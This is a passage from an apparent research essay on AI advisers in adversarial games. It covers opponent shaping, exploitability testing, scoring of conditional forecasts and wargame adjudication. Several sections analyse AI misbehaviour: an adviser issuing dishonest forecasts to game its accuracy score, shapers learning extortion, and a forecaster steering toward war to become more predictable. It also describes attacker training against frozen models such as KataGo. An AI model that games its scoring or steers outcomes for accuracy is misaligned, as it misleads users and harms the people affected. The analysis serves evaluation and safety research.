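If each side trains only against the other's latest strategy, training can cycle without settling, as the ambusher keeps following the convoy from road to road. A common remedy is to train against a growing pool of earlier opponents. Suppose the pool starts with an ambusher who always covers the south road. The adviser's best response is to send the convoy north. An ambusher trained against that adviser always covers the north road, and joins the pool. The adviser now looks for the mix of roads with the best worst-case result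 against both ambushers, and finds 4/9. No new ambusher can do better against that mix than the two already in the pool, so training stops.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, used this method to strengthen DUOS, a program that learns a rule for adjusting its own strategy between matches. In each of six rounds, they froze the rule, trained an opponent to exploit it, added this exploiter to the pool and resumed training. The exploiter could read DUOS's current strategy before choosing its own.

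They measured the effect in matching pennies, where two players each show heads or tails. One player wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. DUOS's exploitability, its loss to an opponent who knows its strategy and responds as well as possible, fell from 0.376 to 0.144. Choosing heads or tails at random would have reduced it to zero, so DUOS remained exploitable even in one of the simplest games. KataGo likewise still lost to new attackers after nine rounds of training against earlier ones.

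When a conflict isn't zero-sum, developers must also choose the simulated adversary's objective. An adversary trained only to hurt the user would mobilise at the border every night, since this always lowers the user's payoff by 2, and the adviser would never learn the value of restraint. Lee and colleagues train each exploiter to maximise its own payoff, but how often it appears in training depends partly on how much it lowers DUOS's payoff.

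### A response model fitted to data

An adviser trained through self-play learns nothing about the habits of a particular adversary. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy-Augmented Planning for Large Language Models via Opponent Exploitation*, built a system that looks for such habits in MicroRTS, a simple war game in which two sides gather resources, build units and attack in real time. They described each strategy by six features, such as how many workers gather resources and whether the army attacks or defends. They had a language model write a varied set of strategies, played every pair against each other, and trained a neural network on the results to predict which strategy would win.

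During a new game, a language model reads a summary of the opponent's moves and identifies the opponent's strategy. The system then searches for the strategy most likely to beat it, and repeats the process at regular intervals. The system performed 85% better than the baseline methods.

The network predicts which of two strategies will win, but not how an opponent will change its strategy after seeing it countered. The system detects such a change only at its next check, so its plans are response-blind even though it updates them often. A true response model would estimate *p*(*s* | *r*), the adversary's behavior under each rule the adviser might follow. Fitting one requires records of the adversary's behavior under several rules, but the convoy has records from only one. Its commander would have to deliberately vary the advice or use data about similar adversaries.

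*SOM* (2026) has a language model build an explicit causal model linking observable factors to an opponent's decisions before it predicts the opponent's moves. An adviser could include the user's own visible actions among those factors, but would still need varied data to check the links.

Errors in a fitted model do more damage the further ahead the adviser plans. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formula for the longest horizon over which planning with an inaccurate model is guaranteed to be safe. The horizon is unlimited for a perfect model and shrinks almost to a single step for a maximally inaccurate one.

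Suppose a model predicts that the ambusher will take 20 days to notice that the convoy always goes north. Over 30 days, an adviser who trusts this prediction would recommend north for 20 days and the 4/9 mix for the last 10, for an expected total of 184. If the ambusher moves after only 10 days, the total is 114, less than the 133 from using the mix throughout. Switching to the mix after 10 days would yield 159 whether the ambusher would have moved after 10 days or 20.

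### Influencing what the adversary learns

Opponent shaping means acting to influence how another player learns. An adviser might recommend sending empty lorries south for a week, so that the ambusher is on the south road when an important convoy goes north.

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen et al., 2017) introduced the approach with a method called LOLA. Let θ¹ and θ² be the numbers that define the two players' strategies, and *V*¹(θ¹, θ²) the first player's expected payoff. A naive learner adjusts θ¹ to increase *V*¹ as though θ² were fixed. A LOLA learner instead adjusts θ¹ to increase *V*¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), where Δθ² is the opponent's next learning step. That step depends on θ¹ because the opponent learns from what the first player does.

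The border game shows the difference. If the user patrols with probability *x* and the rival mobilises with probability *y*, the user's average payoff is 2 − 2*y* + *x*. A naive user takes *y* as given, so it always patrols more. The rival's payoff rises with *y* at a rate of 2*x* − 1, so its next learning step is η(2*x* − 1), where η is the size of the steps it takes. After that step, the user's payoff is

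2 − 2*y* + 2η + (1 − 4η)*x*

If η is above ¼, this falls as *x* rises, and a LOLA user patrols less. The rival then learns to stand down. If η is below ¼, the LOLA user patrols more, as a naive user would, because LOLA looks only one step ahead and such a small step by the rival doesn't make up for the loss from patrolling less.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Naive learners usually ended up defecting. Two LOLA learners arrived at tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates first and then copies the other's last move.

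LOLA assumes that its opponent is a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behavior "arrogant", because LOLA learners act as if they can shape others without having to adapt to being shaped. This can lead to heavy losses in Chicken, a game often used to model nuclear brinkmanship. Two players drive at each other, and whoever swerves loses a little, but both lose 100 if neither does. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022), two LOLA learners playing each other lost an average of 86 each.

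#### M-FOS

Lu and colleagues removed the one-step limit with a method called M-FOS, which treats the opponent's whole course of learning as a larger game. Each move in that game is a strategy for an entire episode of the original one. The opponent learns from each episode before playing the next. After 100 episodes, M-FOS adjusts how it chooses strategies to increase its total payoff. It works by trial and error, so it needs no formula for how the opponent learns.

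In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection −2, while a lone defector gets 0 and the other player −3. Against a naive learner, M-FOS averaged −0.51 and its opponent −2.14. LOLA averaged −1.30 against the same kind of learner. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the opponent was cooperating, then alternated between defecting outright and rewarding cooperation just enough to keep it going.

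M-FOS also beat LOLA, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09. But Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two algorithms and reported the better result. With the other algorithm, their scores were almost equal, at −1.03 and −1.02.

The choice of training opponent affects which strategy an adviser learns. According to *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024), M-FOS commonly learns to exploit when it trains against naive learners, and to reciprocate when two copies train to shape each other. An adviser trained only against naive adversaries could therefore learn to recommend extortion, even to a user who faces a capable adversary.

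#### ShapeLLM

*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) simplified M-FOS into SHAPER, a single network whose memory carries over from one episode to the next. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, October 2025) adapted the idea to language models as ShapeLLM.

Both players were copies of Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion parameters. A trial consisted of five episodes of 20 rounds. The opponent saw the previous round's moves and updated itself after every episode. The shaper also saw a running count of every outcome in the trial so far, and updated itself only when the trial ended, using its total payoff. It could therefore learn to accept a lower payoff in an early episode to change what the opponent did later.

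After training, each pair played 100 games. The table gives average payoffs per round:

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 and 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

The highest payoff in this prisoner's dilemma is 4, for defecting against a cooperator. The shaper helped both sides in the stag hunt, where each player gets 4 if they hunt the stag together, but hunting a hare alone is safer.

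The scores in the first two games depended heavily on how badly the opponent learned. The opponent could have averaged 0 in matching pennies by tossing a coin, and at least 1 in the prisoner's dilemma by always defecting. A competent adversary would probably not accept less for long. Lu and colleagues note that a player who realises the other side can also change its strategy could punish extortion instead of giving in to it.

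Garcia Segura and colleagues checked whether the shaper won only because it had more information. They gave one of two ordinary learners a count of the outcomes in the current episode, and that learner gained no advantage in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. In Chicken it seemed to benefit, but the advantage reversed when they changed the opponent's starting behavior. But this count restarted with every episode, while the shaper's count covered the whole trial, so the test doesn't fully separate the effect of longer memory from the effect of the training method.

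They tested one small model in games with two actions per side, where players could answer only with a single token and so couldn't threaten or negotiate. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) goes further by training language models that negotiate, and it aims to teach them to cooperate without being exploited. Its method, Advantage Alignment, encourages actions that help the other player when the learner's recent results have been better than expected, and discourages those actions when the results have been worse. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) reports that Advantage Alignment can also handle more than two players and incomplete information.

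#### Shaping without seeing inside the opponent

In simple games, M-FOS had access to its opponent's exact strategy, which an army rarely has. DUOS is closer to an army's situation because, once trained, it uses only its own payoffs and the moves it has seen. In the prisoner's dilemma, naive learners who faced DUOS began by cooperating about half the time and ended by cooperating 93% of the time, while DUOS ended at 16%.

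Lee and colleagues then had DUOS play its final strategy, unchanged, from the first match. The naive learners cooperated only 14% of the time. Their earlier cooperation had depended on the order in which DUOS changed its behavior. The effect of an adviser that shapes an adversary over months also depends on the order of its recommendations, so anyone who judges them one at a time may misunderstand them.

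In Coin Game, two players collect coins on a small grid and can take coins that "belong" to the other. DUOS did not shape its opponent in this game and learned like an ordinary learner. Lee and colleagues suspect that the form of rule they allowed it was too restrictive.

### What a good simulator saves

An adviser can't practise on a real adversary for very long. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners*, by Handina, Li and colleagues, works out how much of that practice a simulator can replace. The user faces the same adversary repeatedly without knowing its payoffs, and wants a result close to the Stackelberg payoff, the most a leader can get by committing first. The adversary is a no-regret learner, so over a long game it does nearly as well as it would have with any single fixed action. Many standard learning algorithms have this property.

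The user can find the best commitment by testing one mix after another and noting how the adversary responds. But some no-regret learners respond to the average of everything they have seen. After 100 days of northern convoys, a few days in the south barely change that average, so each new test must last long enough to outweigh all the earlier ones. If the first test takes one round and each later test takes as long as everything before it, 20 tests take more than 500,000 rounds. Earlier work proved that against some such learners, the number of rounds must grow exponentially with the number of actions the user has.

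The adviser can play one mix against a simulated adversary until the adversary settles on a response, then reset the simulator and try another mix. Handina and colleagues proved that with this method, the total number of interactions, including those with the simulator, grows only polynomially with the number of actions on each side and the precision required. If each test took one round, the 20 tests would take 20 rounds.

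A simulator can misjudge many of the adversary's aims and still be useful, provided that it leads the user to a good commitment. Handina and colleagues measure the simulator's error by how much the user would lose by committing to the strategy that looks best in it. If that loss is δ, the user ends up within δ + ε of the Stackelberg payoff, where ε is the precision of the search.

### When the prediction might be wrong

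The theorem assumes a good simulator. A cautious user who can't be sure of that would want a method that comes close to the Stackelberg payoff when the prediction is accurate and has no regret when it isn't. Handina and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee both in every game against every no-regret learner.

Their proof uses an adversary that pretends to have different aims. In the border game, for example, an adviser might correctly predict that the rival will stand down if the user patrols on 49% of nights. The user tries it, but the rival mobilises anyway. This bluff lowers the rival's payoff by only 0.02 a night, but if the user gives up and patrols every night, the rival gets 1 a night instead of 0.51.

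The user can't tell this bluff from a wrong prediction. If it gives up in response to a bluff, it abandons a strategy that would have worked. If it persists when the prediction was wrong, it averages 0.49 a night instead of the 1 it would have got by patrolling every night.

The bluff works because the adversary only has to do well over the whole game, so it can make bad moves for a long stretch. If it must instead respond well within every window of a known length, then in games with two actions per side the user can check the adviser's prediction. Suppose the adviser predicts that the rival will mobilise once patrols exceed 48%. The user can patrol at 45% for one window and at 51% for another. If the rival stands down at the lower rate and mobilises at the higher one, its threshold lies between them and the prediction is close enough to use.

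In larger games, this check may be no faster than ignoring the prediction and studying the adversary directly. Handina and colleagues show that confirming a predicted strategy can take a number of rounds proportional to the length of the window times the number of actions available to one side times the number available to the other. With a 20-day window, 10 patrol routes and 10 targets, that is on the order of 2,000 days.

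They offer a more modest method, in which the user runs a safe learning algorithm for one window and the predicted strategy for the next. If the predicted strategy doesn't do clearly better, the user runs the safe algorithm again before dropping the prediction, because the trial itself may have changed how the adversary behaves. The user then keeps whichever did better. Against adversaries who must respond well within every window, this method does at least as well as some outcome that two safe learners could have reached together, and sometimes better.

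Handina and colleagues tried it in a simulated park of nine squares, with a herd of six elephants in one square and single elephants in two others. Rangers gain the number of elephants in a square if they catch a poacher there, and lose that number if the poacher strikes there while the square is unguarded. The best commitment guards the herd 13 days in 19 and each lone elephant 3 days in 19. If the poacher still goes for the herd, the rangers gain about 2.2 a day on average. A misleading adviser recommended guarding the herd every day, which sends the poacher to a lone elephant, so the rangers lose 1 a day. The method followed the good advice but stopped following the misleading adviser. The elephant counts came from tracking data, but learning algorithms played the poachers.

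### Limiting the loss

The user can also exploit a prediction a little without testing it first, while capping the possible loss. If the convoy's commander will accept a guaranteed average of 3.44 instead of 4.44, the adviser can recommend north 57% of the time. The convoy then averages 5.02 if the ambusher keeps covering the south road on 70% of days.

A restricted Nash response is the best strategy against an opponent who follows the predicted behavior with probability *p* and otherwise plays freely. At *p* = 0 it is an equilibrium strategy, and at *p* = 1 it exploits the prediction fully. In the convoy game, the response jumps directly from the 4/9 mix to "always north" at about *p* = 0.63. Larger games often allow a better trade-off between exploiting the opponent and being exploitable. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) reports that against one opponent in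 Leduc hold'em, a miniature form of poker, the response at *p* = 0.5 captured 46% of the possible gain with only 6% of the exploitability of the full best response.

Their own method begins with an equilibrium strategy and counts the opponent's actions. It treats a habit as real only when the counts clearly rule out equilibrium play, and then assumes the smallest deviation that fits the data. From this cautious model it computes restricted responses for several values of *p*. Before playing a response, it calculates the most a perfect opponent could win against it, and discards the response if that amount exceeds a loss budget. This calculation doesn't use the opponent model, so a bad model can reduce the player's profit but can't make the expected loss exceed the budget.

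Against 24 scripted opponents in Leduc hold'em, the method eventually earned 6.2 times as much per hand as a method that waited for strong evidence and then fully exploited the opponent. Every strategy it played stayed within the budget. A method that used the same model but switched at random between the equilibrium strategy and a full best response exceeded the budget 13.6 times over, because the mixture kept much of the best response's weakness.

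*Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) compares similar methods in poker when players see an opponent's cards only if the hand goes to a showdown, much as rangers find snares only where they patrol. The unrestricted best response to the fitted model earned the most, but its worst case broke the safety limit against every opponent tested.

Caution makes these methods slow to act on small habits. In the largest game Li and Huang tried, short matches often ended before the method had confirmed any deviation. With a simple statistical test, the convoy would need about 13 days of records to distinguish an ambusher who covers the south road 70% of the time from one who covers it at the equilibrium rate of 44%. If the ambusher covered it 50% of the time, the convoy would need more than 300 days.

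The guarantee also depends on calculating a perfect opponent's best reply exactly. Li and Huang could do this because their games were small, zero-sum and fully specified. A military adviser has no complete list of what an enemy might do. It could check a plan against every response its developers had thought of, but the resulting limit on losses would not cover a response they had missed, such as an attack on the data centre.

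## How could one test whether such advice works?

The usual test of a forecaster is to hold back part of the record, ask for forecasts of it and count how many come true. For the convoy, this test wrongly favours "always north", however long the record, because the held-back days, like the rest, come from an ambusher who had never faced a convoy that always goes north.

### What past records leave out

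Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, calculated how large the error can get. In their simplest model, a forecast shifts the outcome by α times its value. A model that learned from records made under old forecasts then has an extra squared error under new ones of α² times the average squared gap between the old and new forecasts. At the depot, α had a magnitude of 0.5, and the records came from nights without guards, which is what a forecast of 0 would have produced. Under a new forecast of 0.8, the adviser expects attacks on 80% of nights but they occur on 40%, which adds a squared error of 0.25 × 0.64 = 0.16.

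Records made after the adviser arrived may not help either. Suppose the adviser forecasts an attack on every foggy night and on no others, and the foggy nights are quiet. The fog and the forecast explain this equally well. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that in general such data cannot separate the two, because the same conditions always produce the same forecast. If the adviser instead stays silent on a random tenth of foggy nights, comparing those nights with the rest reveals the effect of the forecast. A forecast with only two levels can also help, since two nights with nearly the same fog may fall on opposite sides of the threshold and get different forecasts. Both methods require a log of every forecast. The proofs also assume that forecasts don't alter the conditions they are based on, which fails if the ambusher feeds the adviser false sightings.

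### Measuring exploitability

Another kind of test measures how badly the advice does against an adversary who knows it. In a zero-sum game with value *v*, let π be the adviser's rule, *b* the adversary's strategy and *u*(π, *b*) the user's average payoff. Then

exploitability(π) = *v* − (minimum over *b* of *u*(π, *b*))

Always going north has an exploitability of 4.44 − 0 = 4.44. Going north two times in three has an exploitability of 4.44 − 2.67 = 1.78, and the 4/9 mix has an exploitability of zero. These payoffs depend on where the lorries actually go, so a test has to cover the adviser and the user together. The commander who overrules half of the recommendations to go south raises the exploitability of the 4/9 mix from zero to 2.22.

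In large games nobody can calculate the minimum, so researchers freeze the adviser and train an attacker against it. Because only the attacker is learning, this is an ordinary learning problem. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, tried this in two small games, Liar's Dice and Leduc poker, where they could also calculate the exact answer. Their attackers found between 86% and more than 99% of the true exploitability. Ordinary matches revealed much less. One Leduc player lost 0.72 a hand to an opponent close to equilibrium, but would have lost about 2.4 to a best response.

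The loss an attacker inflicts is only a lower bound on what the adviser can lose, because a better attacker may exist. A failed attack therefore proves little. In chess, Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker that beat an early version of a program, but they found no exploit in versions with at least twice as much training. They suspect that the attacker never won a game against those versions and so had no wins to learn from.

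Testing a defence against only the original attacker can make it look perfect when a retrained attacker could still beat it. After extra training on positions with ring-shaped groups of stones, the Go program KataGo never lost to the original attacker that had exploited its mistakes in such positions. Tseng and colleagues then resumed that attacker's training against the defended version, and its win rate rose from 0% to 92%. This further training used 8% as much computing as the defence.

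Developers should therefore train new attackers after every change to the adviser and report how much computing the attackers used. They may also need one attacker for each position in the game. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) uses this method to test an AI that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Some attackers need little training. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, a 7-billion-parameter language model began to exploit a frozen 120-billion-parameter model after about 50 training steps.

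If the conflict isn't zero-sum, the attacker in the test and any simulated adversary used in training should each maximise their own payoff, and the test should report the user's payoff.

### When the adviser is a language model

A language model may be given the right odds and still fail to follow them. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) told six models to choose between two options with stated probabilities. When the probabilities were unequal, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash picked the more likely option every time. With access to a random number generator, all six models came close to the stated odds. But when they had to work out the odds themselves, in a version of matching pennies, four of the six remained exploitable even with the generator. An opponent could earn about 4% to 14% more than its equilibrium payoff against them.

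To measure this gain, Foster used half of each model's replies to choose the opponent's best response and the other half to score it. Using the same replies for both would make chance patterns look like weaknesses. For example, in 20 tosses of a fair coin, the more common side comes up 59% of the time on average, so an attacker who picks a side after seeing the tosses appears to have found a flaw.

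Advice can also be predictable even when its overall frequencies match the equilibrium. In one role of the symmetric game, the model Gemma 4 chose whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies. Foster had listed each action first equally often, so the model chose each one exactly half the time, as the equilibrium requires. An opponent who knew the prompt could have predicted every reply. The attacker in a test therefore needs to see everything that a real adversary might see, including the prompt.

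### An experiment with twelve arms

Exploitability describes the worst case. Testing whether advice helps against an adversary who has to discover the weakness would require varying both the advice and the adversary's knowledge.

The user would get response-blind advice, response-aware advice or no advice. The adversary would be unaware of the adviser, know only that it exists, have a copy of it, or see its output. Crossing these conditions gives 12 arms. Each pair of players would stay in one arm for a match of many rounds, to give the adversary time to adapt. Even an unaware adversary can watch the user's moves, so the experimenters should report early and late rounds separately.

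| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Response-blind advice and no advice, adversary unaware | Does the forecast help when the adversary can react only to moves? |
| No advice, adversary unaware and aware | Does belief in an adviser change the adversary's behavior by itself? |
| Response-blind advice, adversary aware and holding a copy | How much does the user lose when the adversary can predict the advice? |
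| Response-aware advice, adversary holding a copy and seeing the output | Does a leak of the day's recommendation do more harm than a leak of the rule? |
| Response-aware and response-blind advice, same adversary condition | Is it worth modelling the response to an adversary with that much access? |

The last comparison matters most, and its result should depend on the adversary's access. Suppose the convoy's response-aware adviser always uses the 4/9 mix. It does 2.56 worse than "always north" while the ambusher keeps its habit and 4.44 better once the ambusher has a copy. If the ambusher sees each morning's recommendation, both advisers get nothing. An experiment with only one of these conditions could therefore favour either adviser, and an average over all of them would not show how well either does against any particular adversary. The designers must also decide whether to tell the adviser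 which condition it is in. An adviser that knew the ambusher was unaware could recommend north and do as well as "always north".

In two of the arms, the user has no adviser, but the adversary has a copy of the software or sees its output. These arms are needed because an adversary can use the software both to predict the user and to advise itself. Mattsson and colleagues describe a treasure game that shows the second use on its own. If only the attacker hears where the treasure is, the defender's average falls from ½ to ¼. Without these arms, an experimenter might blame the advice for harm that the adversary could have done with the software even if the user had no adviser.

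The "aware" condition without an adviser seems to require lying to players by telling them that their opponent has one. Experimenters could instead tell every player in the aware condition that two in three opponents have an adviser, which is true if the three kinds of advice are equally common. This would measure the effect of suspecting that an opponent has an adviser, which may be weaker than the effect of knowing it.

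Experimenters should log both the advice users receive and what they do, since officers in the Los Angeles rail trial often overruled their random schedules. But they should compare users by the advice they received, whether or not the users followed it. Users who accept advice may be weaker players, as the novices in Diplomacy were, so comparing them with users who refuse it would confuse the effect of advice with the effect of skill.

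### How many games?

Suppose that without advice the user wins 50% of games, and with it 60%. The number of independent games needed in each of the two arms is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 385

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% if the advice has no effect, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real ten-point rise. The 12 arms would need 4,620 games in total.

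Published studies are far smaller. Gu and colleagues used 12 games of Diplomacy, Payne used 21 simulated crises, and the rail trial lasted 21 days. A study with 12 games in each arm could reliably detect only a rise from 50% to well above 90%.

Counting turns instead of games doesn't solve the problem, because a player who is ahead on one turn is usually ahead on the next. Gu and colleagues recorded 1,070 player turns, about 89 per game. If an experiment fixed the advice for a whole game, even a correlation of 0.05 between turns would mean that 89 turns provided only about as much information as 16 independent ones.

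Testing whether the benefit of response-aware advice depends on the adversary's access requires even more games, because the test compares two differences. Detecting a ten-point change in the benefit would take about 780 games in each of the four arms involved, and detecting a five-point change would take more than 3,000 in each.

Researchers can't run a realistic game with human players this many times. At three hours a game, as in the Diplomacy study, 4,620 games would take almost 14,000 hours. In a commentary for the European Leadership Network, Peter Rautenbach recommends experimental wargames with simplified rules, in which researchers vary whether players have AI decision support and repeat the game dozens or hundreds of times. That could be enough for two arms, but not for 12. Short abstract games take less time, and some have known answers that researchers can use to detect a faulty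 set-up. In the treasure game, private advice should raise the defender's average from ½ to ¾, and if players otherwise search at random, about 24 games per arm would be enough to detect the increase.

When language models play both sides, money is the main limit on sample size. Foster collected 1,440 replies for most decisions by the models that ran on local hardware, which gave an 88% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point departure from 50%.

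### Scoring a forecast when only one branch happens

An adviser might give two forecasts, one assuming the user discloses its plan to the adversary and one assuming it keeps the plan secret. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) prove in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that a correct set of conditional forecasts always exists if the forecasts affect the outcome only through the variable they are conditional on. Disclosure meets this requirement if the user reveals a fixed message, such as a plan to double the guard, but not if the adversary reads the forecast itself, because the adversary can then react to the forecast directly.

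Scoring the forecasts is the harder problem, because the user either discloses or doesn't, and only the forecast for the chosen option can be checked. In an example adapted from Boeken and colleagues, the true chance of an attack is 50% with disclosure and 75% with secrecy, and the user picks whichever option has the lower forecast. If the adviser reports these chances honestly, the user discloses, and the adviser's average squared error is 0.25. If the adviser dishonestly forecasts 80% with disclosure and 75% with secrecy, the user keeps the plan secret, and the error falls to 0.19 because a 75% risk is easier to predict than an even one. The dishonest adviser gets a better score even though the user suffers more attacks. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes the same weakness in markets where traders forecast the results of several options and the organiser always picks the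 one with the best forecast.

One remedy is to randomise disclosure. The user follows the better forecast on 90% of nights and does the opposite on a random 10%, then divides each night's error by the probability of the branch that occurred. Errors in the rare branch therefore count ten times, which exactly offsets their rarity. On average, the adviser's score includes its errors in both branches, whatever the user prefers. Honest forecasts now have a lower error score (0.25 + 0.19 = 0.44) than dishonest ones (0.34 + 0.19 = 0.53).

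The user suffers about 2.5 extra attacks in every 100 nights. Only about ten of those nights come from the rare branch, too few to estimate its attack rate closely. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes avoiding random decisions by scoring forecasts of an observable stand-in for each option's result. This depends on finding a good stand-in.

Boeken and colleagues suggest removing the part of the score that the adviser can't control. If the true probability is *p* and the forecast is *f*, the average squared error is (*p* − *f*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The second part measures how hard the outcome is to predict, and the dishonest adviser exploited it. If there are at least two observations in each branch that occurs, the user can estimate the first part and score only that. The adviser then gains nothing by steering the user toward predictable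 outcomes. But this score doesn't penalize a false forecast for a branch that never occurs, so checking both forecasts still requires some random disclosure.

Their other solution is to reward the adviser mainly for the user's results, with a bonus for accuracy. The bonus must be smaller than the gap between the best option and the next best. In the example, if each night without an attack earns 1, the bonus must stay below 0.25, or the adviser could again earn more by misleading the user.

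The 12-arm experiment already assigns disclosure at random, so researchers could use it to score both forecasts without asking any user to act against its interests in a real conflict.

### Who decides what happened?

The convoy game needs no umpire because the payoff table determines each day's result. In a wargame where players can try anything, an umpire has to decide whether a raid succeeds. Wargamers distinguish rigid adjudication, which follows fixed rules, from free adjudication, which relies on the umpire's judgment. In semi-rigid adjudication, the umpire starts from the rules and may adjust the result.

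In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) had AI judges rule again on 378 actions from nine scripted games. The die rolls stayed the same, so any change in the outcome came from the judge. A second run with the same judge changed 3% to 6% of outcomes under the semi-rigid method and 14% to 16% under the free one. Replacing Claude Opus 5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the share of changed outcomes by only about 3 percentage points over a second run, and nine games were too few to confirm that difference.

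Such noise makes real effects harder to detect. Suppose a single ruling decides each game and the judge errs equally often in both directions. If two runs of the judge disagree 15% of the time, a true ten-point rise in the win rate shrinks to a measured rise of about 8.4 points, and each arm needs about 550 games instead of the 385 needed with an error-free judge. With 4.5% disagreement, each arm needs about 420.

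Checking the overall success rate isn't enough, because it can barely move even when many individual rulings change. In one exercise, a panel of four AI judges gave 40 outcomes that differed from the rulebook's, but the total number of successes changed by only eight because most of the differences cancelled out. One published conclusion about the exercise depended on 15 rulings, and whenever a judge was run a second time, the number of games supporting that conclusion changed. Epstein recommends reporting how many rulings each conclusion depends on and how often the judge's rulings change when it is run again.

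Fixed rules are steadier, but they can favour one adviser. In Epstein's exercise, players stated their own odds of success, and the rulebook converted these into a target for a 20-sided die. An action with stated odds of 60% needed a roll of 9 or higher, while one with stated odds of 90% would have needed only 3 or higher. An adviser that exaggerated its chances would win more often under this rule without giving better advice. A test of advisers should therefore take the odds from a source that neither player controls.

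An AI judge may also miss what the adviser misses, particularly if both run on the same model. Epstein cites earlier work in which AI judges favoured text they had written themselves. Using a judge from another developer, and withholding which arm each game belongs to, would reduce this risk. None of these precautions shows that the rulings are right. Epstein could measure only how consistent the judges were, because no human umpires ruled on the same 378 actions.

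Even correct rulings may be the wrong measure of whether advice works. In experiments with the card game Coup, Huynh found that a program trained to copy recorded play clearly beat one trained by trial and error when both were scored on short-term rewards. When the reward reflected winning, the trial-and-error method beat every alternative. Similarly, an adviser that gives up a convoy today to mislead the ambusher for a month would score poorly if graded daily.

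Ellison and Shepherd (2025), in *Might wargaming be another instance*, object to judging decisions by their success, since luck and differences in experience also affect who wins. This objection is strong when lessons are drawn from one game, but much weaker for hundreds of games with random assignment, where luck and experience even out between the groups. Even then, an adviser can win for reasons it did not predict. If it had to forecast the adversary's response before each move, the experimenters could check whether it won because it predicted those responses correctly.

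### From test adversaries to real ones

Results from one simulated opponent sometimes carry over to another. In *Loyal Agents* (2026), two small language models trained against one larger model and learned to protect the interests of the person they represented. They kept more than 80% of their gains against Claude Haiku 4.5, which they had not trained against. But both opponents were language models, which may make similar mistakes. CoupVisor's scores also changed greatly with the mix of scripted opponents.

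Students may not be good stand-ins for professionals either. Foster notes that individual laboratory subjects often depart from equilibrium, while tennis players and penalty takers, who play such games repeatedly for high stakes, come closer to it. An experienced commander may not have the habits that an adviser can exploit in students. Experiments with students would then make response-blind advice look better than it is.

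Language models can share the students' habits. One version of Foster's game raised a player's reward for one action, although the equilibrium probability of choosing it stayed at one half. Laboratory subjects chose that action 96% of the time, and the six models chose it between 95% and 99.7% of the time when they reasoned first. Agreement between a student experiment and a language-model simulation is therefore weak evidence that either describes a trained opponent.

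Weaknesses found in an experiment are more likely to carry over to real use than good scores are. The ring attack on KataGo also worked against other Go programs, and human experts could use it too. If a student with a copy of the adviser can beat its user within an afternoon, a military staff with the same copy and several months can probably do so too, but the staff might also succeed where the student fails. Experimenters could narrow this gap by giving the copy to experienced players, allowing them weeks to study it, and paying them for every weakness they find.

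## What can go wrong when an adviser reasons about its own influence?

A forecaster that can affect the outcome has two ways to be accurate. It can describe the world better, or it can push the world toward something easier to describe. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the first learning and the second steering. Let φ stand for the model in use now and θ for a proposed replacement. The replacement's performative risk, its average loss on the data it will itself produce, is

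PR(θ) = Risk(θ, *D*(φ)) + [Risk(θ, *D*(θ)) − Risk(θ, *D*(φ))]

The first term measures learning, which is the replacement's loss on the data that the current model produces. The bracket measures steering, which is the change in loss caused by changing the data. The equation is true by definition, since the first term cancels out, but it shows that a model can describe the present worse and still get a lower loss if it makes the future predictable enough.

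### A forecast that brings on a war

Suppose an adviser forecasts war with probability θ. The user mobilises in proportion, the rival mobilises in reply, and the true chance of war becomes 0.1 + 0.8θ. The only forecast that matches the resulting chance of war is 50%, and its average squared error is 0.25.

If the adviser forecasts certain war instead, its error on the present data would be 0.5. But the mobilisation raises the chance of war to 90%, so the actual error is 0.1. The learning term is 0.5 and the steering term is −0.4. A forecast of no war would also have an error of 0.1, because the chance of war would fall to 10%. A reward for accuracy is therefore the same for near-certain war and near-certain peace. If the chance of war were two percentage points higher at every forecast, the error would be 0.08 for predicting war and 0.12 for predicting peace, so the adviser would earn more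 by predicting war.

The danger comes from any process that compares forecasts by results that the forecasts themselves affected. Ordinary retraining would not lead to it, because each round treats the latest frequency of war as fixed, so the forecast drifts back to 50%.

### Incentives that a training method can uncover

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that developers can introduce such a process without changing the reward. They call an incentive hidden when a behavior would improve performance but training gives the learner no credit for it, so the learner doesn't pick it up.

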